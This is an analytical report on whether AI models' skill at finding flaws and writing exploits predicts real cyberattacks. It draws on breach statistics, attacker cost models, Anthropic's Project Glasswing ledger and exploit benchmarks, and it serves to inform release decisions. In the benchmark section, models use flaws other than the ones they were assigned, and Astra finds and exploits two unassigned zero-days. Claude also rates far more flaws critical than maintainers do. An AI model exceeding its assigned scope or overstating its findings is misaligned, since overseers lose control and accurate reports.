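Part of the gap arises because the companies count different steps of an attack. Verizon's 31% refers to the first step. Stolen passwords are the first step in only 13% of breaches but are used at some point in 39%, according to Passwork, a company that sells password software. The 39% is close to Rapid7's figure, and Rapid7 does not specify that the account was the first way in. The companies may also categorize attacks differently. If a criminal tricks a nurse into revealing a password, one company can file the case under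 phishing and another under valid accounts.

The samples also differ. Verizon pools more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), while Rapid7 uses incidents its own teams handled, 82% of them in North America. A company that monitors customers' networks will also catch some intruders who log in and get no further, and these intrusions may never count as breaches under Verizon's definition.

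The rise from 20% to 31% is poor evidence that AI discovery is dangerous. Verizon's data end in October 2025, months before the surge in CVEs. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list that affected them, and that the median time to patch grew by 11 days. An attacker who can expect a hospital to leave a published flaw open for weeks has little reason to look for a secret one.

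### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity combined two public lists of flaws that researchers had found with AI, one covering CVEs credited to Anthropic and the other kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. The ratio for flaws in general is 1.4%, so Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited.

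The conclusion may be right, but the comparison is faulty. The 1.3% is the share of a particular group of flaws that attackers went on to use, while the 1.4% includes hundreds of old flaws that belong to no such group. A fairer comparison is with the 0.6% of new CVEs that attackers used within a month. The 0.6% is somewhat too low, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than that. But even if every exploited flaw in VulnCheck's count that was less than a year old had come out in the first half of 2026, the general rate would be only about 1.0%.

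Attackers may exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other flaws. But with only 14 cases, the true exploitation rate could be anywhere between roughly 0.8% and 2.2%, so there may be no difference.

Google's data give a reason to expect AI-found flaws to differ from others. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 39% of the probable AI finds as low risk, compared with 69% of other flaws. It attributes these differences largely to researchers often aiming their AI tools at important infrastructure. People searching the same targets without AI might have found equally serious flaws, but fewer of them.

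Attackers can quickly exploit flaws that researchers find with AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a product that technicians use to control computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more were doing so within a week. They stole data and installed malicious software. Attackers also exploited a serious flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, after a researcher found it by giving Claude a couple of basic prompts. Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend.

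### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of AI vulnerability discovery. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, with partners that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. When Anthropic opened its public ledger in May, it reported 23,019 findings from the project. By Garrity's count in July, 126 of these had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of them.

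The figure of one in 23,019 is nearly meaningless because more than 99% of the findings had not been announced, so attackers could not learn about them from an announcement. One in 126 is a more sensible figure. At the 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found flaws in general, 126 CVEs would include one or two exploited flaws, so Glasswing's result is about what one would expect.

Most of the findings were still waiting to be processed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at the project again when it was nearly five months old. Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had entered the ledger. Of those, developers had fixed 202, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, and 2,096 were with the people who maintain the software. Anthropic says the pace depends on independent human review. Its own dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which doesn't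 match the 202 fixes in the ledger.

It is harder to judge how many of the findings are real. Anthropic claims that 91.4% are, but Garrity doubts this because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixed ones. Withdrawn and duplicate entries make up only 9% of the ledger, which fits Anthropic's claim fairly well, but more than half of the settled cases, which supports Garrity's doubt. Withdrawing a bad report may be quicker than fixing a real flaw, so the ledger is not yet enough to show who is right.

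The evidence on severity is more damaging. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. In curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that many people had already searched for flaws, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities and the maintainers accepted one. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which explains part of the secrecy but not why the ledgers don't add up.

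### Why the low numbers may mislead

The figures for the first half of 2026 are very early. Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Finders conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, which is why Anthropic calls published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. Exploitation takes more time. Half of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded had been public for at least 80 days before anyone saw an attack. Even if a model transformed discovery in April, exploitation records might show little sign of it before the winter.

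Credits are also incomplete. When VulnCheck searched for Anthropic's work in April, it found 75 CVEs containing the company's name. Only 40 credited its researchers or their partners, because most of the others were flaws in Anthropic's own products and related tools. CVE records have no standard label for AI, and cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting a CVE. The comparison group therefore includes many AI-found flaws.

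The most serious problem is that nearly everyone on these lists found a flaw in order to report it, so the 1.3% applies to flaws that the maker was told about and had a chance to fix. A gate on discovery exists mainly to stop people who would keep the flaw secret. If a criminal group uses a model to find the Parcel flaw, no CVE appears until somebody notices the attacks, and even then the record is unlikely to mention AI. The rate may be low partly because patches arrived before attackers did, and it is very weak evidence of what would happen if criminals used the same model.

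Exploited zero-days are better evidence on that point, because attackers have to find them or buy them from someone who did. So far they don't show a large increase. VulnCheck counted 256 flaws in 2025 that attackers were using by the day of publication, or about 128 per half-year, and 116 in the first half of 2026. Some of these were not true zero-days, since attackers can start within hours of an announcement. Google's monthly average rose only from 8 to 11, but its count for August was 22. A one-month jump could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect to see first if attackers had begun using AI to find flaws themselves.

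Attacks may have risen more than the counts show, because some go undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and lasted an average of 393 days. A spy who used an AI-found zero-day in May 2026 might therefore not appear in any count until the middle of 2027. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its zero-day figures may miss cases and change as old incidents come to light. The possibility of missing cases is a reason to be less confident that nothing is happening, but it is not evidence of a hidden rise.

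Finding new flaws may look harmless today partly because patching is so slow. Slow patching gives attackers a reason to prefer published flaws, which may explain why zero-days have risen so little. If hospitals began installing patches within a day, secret flaws would become more valuable and a model's skill at finding them would matter more.

### The case for and against gating on discovery

Zero-days are a reason to base release decisions on how well a model finds vulnerabilities. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations all began as zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. In the Oracle case, criminals were inside customers' systems by August and sent their extortion demands in September. Installing every patch immediately doesn't protect customers from a flaw that has no patch yet. If a model could supply such flaws cheaply, the harm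 could be large even though zero-days are few, because a handful of them can affect a great many victims.

There is also some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. In 18 of the Glasswing cases, the software already had a patch by the time Anthropic reported the flaw, presumably because somebody else had found it in the meantime. Criminals with a comparable model could also find the same flaws, and by Garrity's figures about nine tenths of Glasswing's findings had not yet reached a maintainer.

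However, most attackers do not appear to be short of flaws. They have tens of thousands of new ones to choose from every half-year, and they exploit well under 1% of them within a month. Most of the rest may be useless to criminals, because the product is obscure or the flaw is hard to exploit. Even so, the recent growth in exploitation is mainly in flaws that were already published, and most breaches do not begin with a flaw at all. Restricting a model's release because it can find new flaws would not affect either kind of attack.

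The gate would also burden defenders such as Parcel's maker, though Glasswing suggests the burden is smaller than it first appears. Maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle gain little from another thousand. Anthropic now plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. A short delay in releasing a better bug-finder would barely affect an overloaded project, though it could considerably set back a company with engineers waiting to use it.

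Discovery is also hard to measure. A gate that counted a model's findings would have counted five vulnerabilities in curl when the maintainers accepted only one, and one that relied on Claude's own severity ratings would have counted nearly twice as many critical or high flaws as the maintainers did. A usable test would count only flaws that independent experts confirm, in software that is widely used and exposed to the internet. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and it would lose some of the early warning that makes discovery an attractive measure.

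A high discovery score is a good reason to check promptly whether a model can also exploit the flaws it finds, but on present evidence it is not enough to justify keeping the model from the public. The case for a stricter rule would be much stronger if the number of exploited zero-days stayed near August's level for several months, particularly if investigators traced some of them to attackers who had found the flaws with AI.

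## What does an attack cost, and which step limits attackers?

Attackers leave more than 99% of new flaws alone for at least a month, partly because an attack takes work or money. A gang that already earns enough from an old flaw has little reason to spend money on a new one. How much harm a model adds therefore depends on what work or spending it saves attackers.

### When an attack is worth attempting

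An attacker who wants money goes ahead when

P × G > C

P is the chance that the attack reaches its goal, G is the average gain from a success, and C is the cost of one attempt. For a gang with a one in ten chance of getting $100,000 out of a hospital, the attempt is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit has a fixed cost, F, which the gang pays once however many hospitals it attacks. Working through each hospital's network takes labour, which costs V per hospital. With n targets, the average cost per attempt is C = F/n + V.

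The expected harm, H, is roughly

H = A × P × L

A is the number of attempts, P is the product of the chances of passing each step, and L is the average loss to a victim. Suppose the criminals attack 1,000 hospitals that run Parcel. Their exploit works on 80% of them, and in 25% of those they reach the patient records before anyone stops them. P is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, and with an average loss of $2 million the harm is $400 million. An exploit that worked on every hospital would increase the harm by only a quarter, while reaching the records every time the exploit worked would quadruple it. Making the attack cheaper leaves P unchanged but can increase A, because more hospitals become worth attacking.

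The multiplication treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. A hospital that is slow to patch probably also has nobody watching its network at night. Suppose half of hospitals are careless, and attackers pass each of two steps 80% of the time at careless hospitals and 20% of the time at careful ones. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying gives 25%. The true success rate is 34%, because a hospital that fails to stop one step is more likely to fail to stop the other.

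The model also leaves out the attacker's other options. If an attacker can get a nurse's password for $500, cheaper exploits make no difference until one costs less than that. And states usually don't seek profit. A government may spend millions to read one official's messages. G is then the value of those messages to that government, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

### What attackers earn

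Estimates of the typical ransom differ more than tenfold. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, puts the median payment at $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Sophos (2026) found a median of $769,000 in its survey. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a figure of nearly $60,000 for 2025 from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis probably sees many small victims who never hire a firm like Coveware, which would lower its figure.

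The gang's income depends more on the average payment than on the median, and a few huge payments can raise the average a lot. The average payment Coveware reported for the same quarter was $1,880,612, nearly three times the previous quarter's, even though the median had halved. Much of the increase came from the group Silent Ransom, which extorted law firms. Its members phoned employees, posing as technical support, and in some cases walked into the offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. Some of the quarter's largest ransoms therefore required neither finding a vulnerability nor developing an exploit.

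Fewer victims now pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that about 20% paid in the last quarter of 2025, when the average payment was $591,988. That averages roughly $118,000 per victim, including those that didn't pay, before the gang shares the money with its partners. This overestimates P × G because it excludes attacks that failed before anyone could demand a ransom.

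According to Chainalysis, gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but their total revenue hardly changed. The average claimed attack therefore earned about a third less. Harm doesn't necessarily fall with earnings, because victims that refuse to pay still have to recover. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million.

### What a zero-day costs to make

The best public evidence on the cost of zero-days is old. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from one private source they call BUSBY. They believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

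After finding a usable flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. They finished 71% of the exploits within a month, but one took 955 days. The records did not include how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked people in the trade, who estimated about a month on average.

They then estimated the labour cost. An exploit developer on $150,000 a year, plus 40% for overheads, costs an employer about $805 per working day. A month of searching and 22 days of exploit writing contain about 37 working days, which cost roughly $30,000. At that rate, discovery costs about $17,000 and exploit development about $13,000.

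Discovery looks like the slightly bigger obstacle in this split, but the split excludes failures. Researchers often gave up on a product after a few weeks and tried another. If only one search in four produced a usable flaw, discovery would cost about $69,000 per success, over five times as much as the exploit. Counting failed exploits would narrow that gap, but Ablon and Bogart leave those out too, along with equipment and the work of keeping an exploit running as the software changes.

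Ablon and Bogart estimate that a finished exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody else found and disclosed the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. In the median year, outsiders found 5.7% of the stockpile. That figure probably understates the risk, because an average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13% a year if the risk is constant.

A long-lived zero-day is cheaper to use because its owner can spread the fixed cost over years of operations. AI could raise or lower that cost. It makes new flaws cheaper to find, but if defenders use it to find the same flaws, a secret exploit will stop working sooner and its owner will have less time to recover the cost.

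### Why broker prices are poor evidence

Brokers who buy zero-days advertise prices far above $30,000. According to ForkLog, Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action from the owner and leaves no trace. Its maximum for Android is $5 million. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million for phone exploits.

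These are maximum offers for the hardest targets, and they don't show that anybody received the money. The lists also differ. Red Hot Cyber reports a top price of $4 million at Crowdfense for a Telegram exploit and $2 million at a rival, Advanced Security Solutions. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero's head told TechCrunch competitors were probably paying more than their listed prices. Crowdfense's published maximum was $3 million then, so its later list may reflect a correction as much as a rise in prices.

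Ablon and Bogart heard that brokers and developers commonly exaggerate their prices in public to influence the market. They report that most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Even true prices are a poor guide to the cost of the work, because buyers pay for scarcity and secrecy, and the seller may not have done the work. For example, Underhill's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* connects the US Treasury's sanctions on the exploit broker Operation Zero with a trade in stolen zero-days.

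Price lists are more useful for comparing targets. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that in archived prices from China's Nvwa Project, flaws in firewalls and other edge devices were significantly cheaper than exploits for endpoints, the computers and phones that people use. Edge devices also rank high among the products that attackers hit. Testing a model only on phones and browsers would measure its skill at the expensive end of the market, where relatively few attackers operate.

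### One exploit, thousands of victims

The criminal group CL0P spreads the fixed cost of an attack over many victims. It buys a zero-day exploit for a widely used business program, breaks into as many customers' systems as it can before anyone notices, copies their data and threatens to publish it. In its first such campaign, in 2021, it attacked customers of Accellion, a file-transfer company, with an exploit that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that over 100 organisations were affected, nearly 25% paid, and CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

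If the exploit cost $300,000, that was at most $3,000 per victim. A model that cut the price to a tenth would have saved CL0P $270,000, which is very little compared with tens of millions. The lower price would matter more to a small gang that can't raise $300,000.

Later campaigns did worse. Coveware estimates from its own cases that about 20% of victims paid after the GoAnywhere attacks in early 2023, and about 2.5% after the MOVEit attacks a few months later. It recorded no payments after the Cleo attacks of 2024. The percentages exaggerate the early part of the decline, because MOVEit affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations. That implies 50 to 75 paying victims, compared with 20 to 30 for GoAnywhere. But the returns from Cleo and from the Oracle campaign of 2025 were poor by any measure, even though the data stolen in the Oracle campaign was sensitive and victims often couldn't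 tell what CL0P had taken, which should have made them more willing to pay.

Coveware attributes this to companies learning how little they get for paying. Payment doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach, and criminals often keep the data anyway. By 2025, the step that limited CL0P was therefore getting paid, and better discovery or exploit development would have done little to help with that.

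### Why attackers keep using old exploits

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) proposes that mass attackers avoid unnecessary work, contrary to the standard assumption in computer security that attackers will eventually exploit any flaw they can. A new exploit has a high upfront cost, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. As owners patch their machines, the old exploit earns less, and the attacker pays for a new one only when that income has fallen far enough.

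Their mathematical model takes the number of machines the attacker would have to compromise to pay for the new exploit and subtracts a discounted count of the extra machines that exploit would open up. The waiting time grows with the logarithm of the difference, so it is longer for expensive exploits and shorter for those that reach many new victims. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches almost no new victims, so attackers should rarely bother to write one.

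To test this, Allodi and colleagues used the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, covering up to three years. They collected the data in 2013 and arranged it as about 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of successive attacks on similar machines. They expected the second attack to use the same flaw most often, a different flaw in another version of the program less often, and a different flaw in the same version least often.

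Repeats of the same flaw were the most common in every software category. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plugins, was unclear for servers, and failed for Internet Explorer because of a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to write.

Attackers kept using old exploits for years. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first in about 20% of cases. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had earlier found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

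More recent evidence supports this. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the flaws attackers used most in the third quarter of 2025 were well-known ones in network appliances and business applications. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that flaws several years old still give attackers plenty to exploit. Sanabria had also seen no increase in zero-day use by mid-September, although Google's count for August suggests that an increase may have begun.

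Attackers may stop ignoring new flaws once AI makes exploits cheap, since the theory implies that a lower upfront cost shortens the wait. In the Internet Explorer case, attackers added a second exploit because it was nearly free. That case involves only one pair of flaws, but it shows how attackers might respond to cheaper exploits.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may instead reuse exploits because very few people can write good ones, and everyone else uses what those few produce. They doubt this because many competing sellers trade exploits underground, but they can't rule it out without observing the developers. If attackers want more exploits than they can get, an AI model that writes them could increase attacks almost at once. If attackers already have all the exploits they want, the model adds little until the old ones stop being profitable.

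### A worked example

The effect of making a step cheaper depends on the attacker. The figures below are invented. One gang uses a publicly known flaw in Parcel to attack 50 hospitals that have not installed the patch. A spy agency needs a zero-day to enter a single hardened target. A second gang finds its own zero-day and uses it against 100 hospitals.

| | Gang with a public flaw | Spy agency with one target | Gang with a shared zero-day |
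| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Exploit development | $9,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Labour per target | $5,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Number of targets | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Total cost | $260,000 | $200,000 | $660,000 |
| Saving if discovery costs a tenth as much | Under 1% | 45% | 14% |
| Saving if exploit development costs a tenth as much | 3% | 27% | 8% |
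| Saving if labour costs a tenth as much | 87% | 18% | 68% |

If the cost of discovery fell tenfold, the first gang would save $900 out of $260,000, because it only has to choose a flaw from the catalogue. The spy agency would save nearly half its budget. For both gangs, the largest expense by far is the labour of working through each network, even when they need a zero-day.

Cheaper labour also makes more victims profitable to attack. Suppose small clinics would pay $20,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, so P × G is $2,000. The first gang spends $5,200 per target, so it doesn't attack clinics. Cheaper discovery lowers that cost to $5,182 and cheaper exploit development lowers it to $5,038, but neither makes clinics worth attacking. Cheaper labour lowers it to $700, and the gang can then profitably attack every clinic that has left Parcel unpatched.

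The example assumes that attackers can buy every skill. A gang that knows nobody who can write an exploit may be unable to get one at any price it could afford, so a model's help could determine whether it can attack at all. The example also assumes that attackers can keep using public flaws. If those flaws were patched quickly, the first gang would have to behave like the second, and discovery would rise to about a seventh of its costs.

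### Which step limits which attacker

Orchestration is the bottleneck for opportunistic criminals, who take whichever victims are easiest. Flaws and stolen passwords are plentiful, but somebody still has to work through each network by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware saw intruders move from one machine to others in 76% of its cases, mostly with ordinary administrative tools. Exploit development comes second, because attackers who quickly build an exploit for a newly published flaw can reach victims before they patch. The ransomware group Akira set records for the number of its attacks in July and August 2025 by exploiting a single vulnerability.

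Organised groups that go after large companies are also limited mainly by orchestration, but for them the difficult part comes earlier in the attack, when they try to get in. Large companies usually patch the obvious flaws, so the group has to deceive or bribe someone. The Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through a work computer. Such a high price for one step of an attack suggests that the gang had no cheaper way in. Coveware expected the cost of initial access to rise sharply as groups turned to bigger targets. A model that could impersonate a help desk convincingly would probably help such a group more than one that found new flaws. CL0P is the exception, since its method depends on having an exploit, but it could afford to buy one.

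States are harder to classify. Even experienced cyber commands and intelligence agencies mainly use known exploits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. In that routine work, their limit is probably also orchestration, particularly the skill and patience needed to stay hidden for months. Against a hardened target with no other way in, they are limited by both discovery and exploit development. A decade ago, Ablon and Bogart roughly estimated, using interviews for the search time, that discovery took slightly more labour than exploit development. Exploit development has since become harder on modern phones, where attackers now often have to chain several exploits. It is therefore more likely than discovery to be the bottleneck against the best-protected systems today, but nobody outside these agencies has the figures to confirm this.

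### Has scarce expertise protected most targets?

Sophisticated attacks need experts, who are rare and can attack only so many targets. Irregular calls this traditional protection "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which is fairly safe from an expert intrusion even if its defences are weak, because the experts have more valuable targets. If AI supplies the expertise, the company loses that protection. Irregular expects the change to come through vulnerability research, exploit development and repeated probing of complex systems, even with a person still directing the attack.

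This logic fits the cost model, because a small company offers a small gain, so attacking it may not be worth an expert's time until C falls. Coveware also observes that targeted attacks on large companies cost much more than mass attacks, which supports the idea that expertise is expensive and attackers use it sparingly.

But expertise is a poor explanation for the safety of small companies, because many of them aren't safe. Organisations with 11 to 100 employees made up 38% of Coveware's cases in the last quarter of 2025, more than any other size. Although that share fell to 18% by the second quarter of 2026, ordinary criminals could plainly reach Irregular's 50-person company before AI supplied any expertise. Irregular's claim is only about expert attacks, and experts' lack of interest does little to protect a company that a mediocre gang can already break into.

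Attackers' time limits how many such companies they can attack. If AI does the hours of routine work in each network, these attacks could multiply without any new flaws or exploits. The gangs might not earn much more, since victims are increasingly refusing to pay, but each additional victim would still have to rebuild its systems.

Irregular's argument is strongest for companies with better defences. A firm that patches promptly, protects its logins and trains its staff can keep out most ordinary gangs, and if it is also small, experts have had little reason to spend a month attacking it. The scarcity of expert attackers has protected these firms more than any others, and they would be the first to notice if a model could find a flaw and write the exploit for a few hundred dollars.

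## How well does exploit-writing skill predict harm?

AI models can already write some exploits for a few hundred dollars each. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues estimate an average cost of about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit when failed attempts are included. But GPT-5.5 did not have to find the flaws, and the usual defences were turned off. Whether a score like this predicts attacks depends partly on the test and partly on whether attackers are short of exploits.

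### What the tests give the model

ExploitBench puts a model in the position of a criminal who has just read the patch for Parcel. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch, but no demonstration. Lee and Brumley allow it three attempts of 300 turns each, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. V8's defences stay on. A program checks each step using values that change each run, so the model can't pass by claiming success or memorising an answer. These are serious targets, since Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw.

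In ExploitGym, the model starts in a position more like that of a criminal who has found a public demonstration of a flaw. It gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. To succeed, it has to gain unauthorised control of a separate target and retrieve a secret code that it can't read any other way.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the model a target and a goal, but nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look. The targets include phones, routers, databases and online services running real software, mostly in current versions. The goal might be to read a protected file, and a hidden value again proves success. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels them separately because they test a different skill.

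Irregular designed the test this way because models may have memorized known flaws from their training data. Letting a model hunt for bugs in live software avoids that problem, but the results depend on luck and the choice of target. A bug found this way may also be unreachable in the software as people run it. FrontierCyber fixes the starting point and the goal so that testers can compare models. The comparison is fair only if the models face the same software versions at the same time, because a secret flaw may become public within a month.

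The latest scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading cyber model before Astra.

| Test | Starting point | Success | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Known flaw and its patch | Running code earns full marks; earlier steps earn part marks | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's fresh set, 20 flaws | Known flaw from June to August 2026 | Running code | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits | 39.0% |
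| ExploitGym, 869 flaws | Known flaw and an input that triggers it | Hidden code retrieved through the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | Real system and a goal | Hidden value retrieved | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

### What the scores measure

In May, ExploitBench found a gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that a count of crashes would not have shown. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and fully exploited 18. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 but fully exploited only one, in a separate run with OpenAI's own coding tool. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that the two models looked close on older tests because both scored near the maximum.

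Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each. It made three attempts at each flaw, and the total cost, including failed attempts, came to about $1,400 for every flaw it fully exploited.

By September the test could no longer distinguish the best models. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. To rule out memorised answers, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

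The fall from 100% to 39% is a poor measure of how much Astra had memorised. ExploitBench gives full marks if any of five attempts succeeds, while the new score is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. The new test also covers official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. The comparison between models is more useful. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol, even though Sol had looser limits.

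Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test, although its task was to exploit flaws it had been given. In ExploitGym, too, models used flaws other than the one they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden code 226 times, but only 157 of those used the intended flaw. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 210 and 120. Wang and colleagues use the lower figures as their main result, which suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The higher figures are probably better for predicting harm, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

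When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on, the number Mythos Preview solved fell from 157 to 45, and the number GPT-5.5 solved fell from 120 to 21. Anyone who based release decisions on the first totals would have greatly overestimated what the models could do to a well-configured machine. The two-hour limit, however, led to an underestimate of Mythos Preview, which kept solving more tasks when given six hours. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within 30 minutes.

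ExploitGym's percentages are also hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. Some of its flaws may not be exploitable, and Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task. Across all their runs, models solved 239 tasks. Astra's 42.4% implies about 368 successes, but it was tested on a slightly smaller version of the test and without the time limit, so the difference from May is not purely a gain in skill.

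### Attacks on hardened software

The browser and operating-system exploits behind Astra's Critical rating came from two supervised trials. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code and ordinary research tools, then watched for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several new flaws in the operating system and took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. An intruder would already need to be able to run programs on the machine to use this second exploit, so it would be one part of a larger attack.

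These trials are impressive, but two successes don't show how often Astra would succeed against other hardened software. On FrontierCyber, which has many more targets, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the seven Elite. Irregular found zero-days in that work too. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the test ran without a further layer of protection that an attacker would normally have to defeat.

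The difficulty labels are only predictions, because Irregular can't know in advance how hard it is to find a flaw that nobody has found. The labels don't seem very accurate, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. The failure on Elite challenges is also fairly weak evidence, because a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in five.

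### The case for gating on exploit development

*The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the 40,085 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, or about 1%. If the other 99% are safe partly because nobody has written a good exploit for them, a model that writes exploits on demand could make many of them dangerous.

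Speed is a particular worry because patching is slow. Mythos Preview's successful exploits in ExploitGym took an average of 55 minutes, while the human developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days. The ExploitGym exploits were easier because the defences were off, but even if the model took ten times as long, the criminals would have an exploit for Parcel before most hospitals had scheduled the update.

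React2Shell, a flaw in software used to build websites, shows how quickly attackers can move once exploits are available. The software's makers disclosed the flaw in early December 2025, and by the end of the month Condon and colleagues had counted 236 working public exploits for it, the most for any flaw on record. Hackers linked to China, North Korea and Iran used it, as did a ransomware group and several networks of hijacked machines. Condon and colleagues point out that the code was public and many sites were vulnerable by default, so the case is better evidence about easy flaws in popular software than about flaws in general.

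Exploits also differ in reliability. An attacker may get only one try before a crash alerts the victim, so an exploit that works half the time is much less useful than one that nearly always works. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complicated.

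In cryptocurrency, an exploit can be nearly the whole attack. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money automatically, so a thief who exploits one can take the money without first working through a victim's network. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Few tests of cyber skill come this close to measuring actual losses, although a couple of contracts that hold a lot of money can account for much of the total.

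Exploit skill may also give early warning. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on Irregular's hardest tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Models at that time still lost track of their plans in large, realistic environments. Less than a year later, Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios. A developer that had treated the jump in exploit skill as a warning would have had most of a year to prepare.

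### The case against

Attackers already have far more public exploits than they use. Condon and colleagues counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Attackers exploited 422 flaws, which is at most about 4% of those with public exploit code. The number of flaws with same-year exploits grew by 16.5%, though CIO Dive reports this figure as growth in the number of exploits.

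Much of the new code was AI-generated and did not work, so the surplus is smaller than it looks. But even if half of the 10,480 flaws had only fake or broken code, attackers would have used at most about 8% of the other half. A missing exploit can't be the main reason they ignored the rest.

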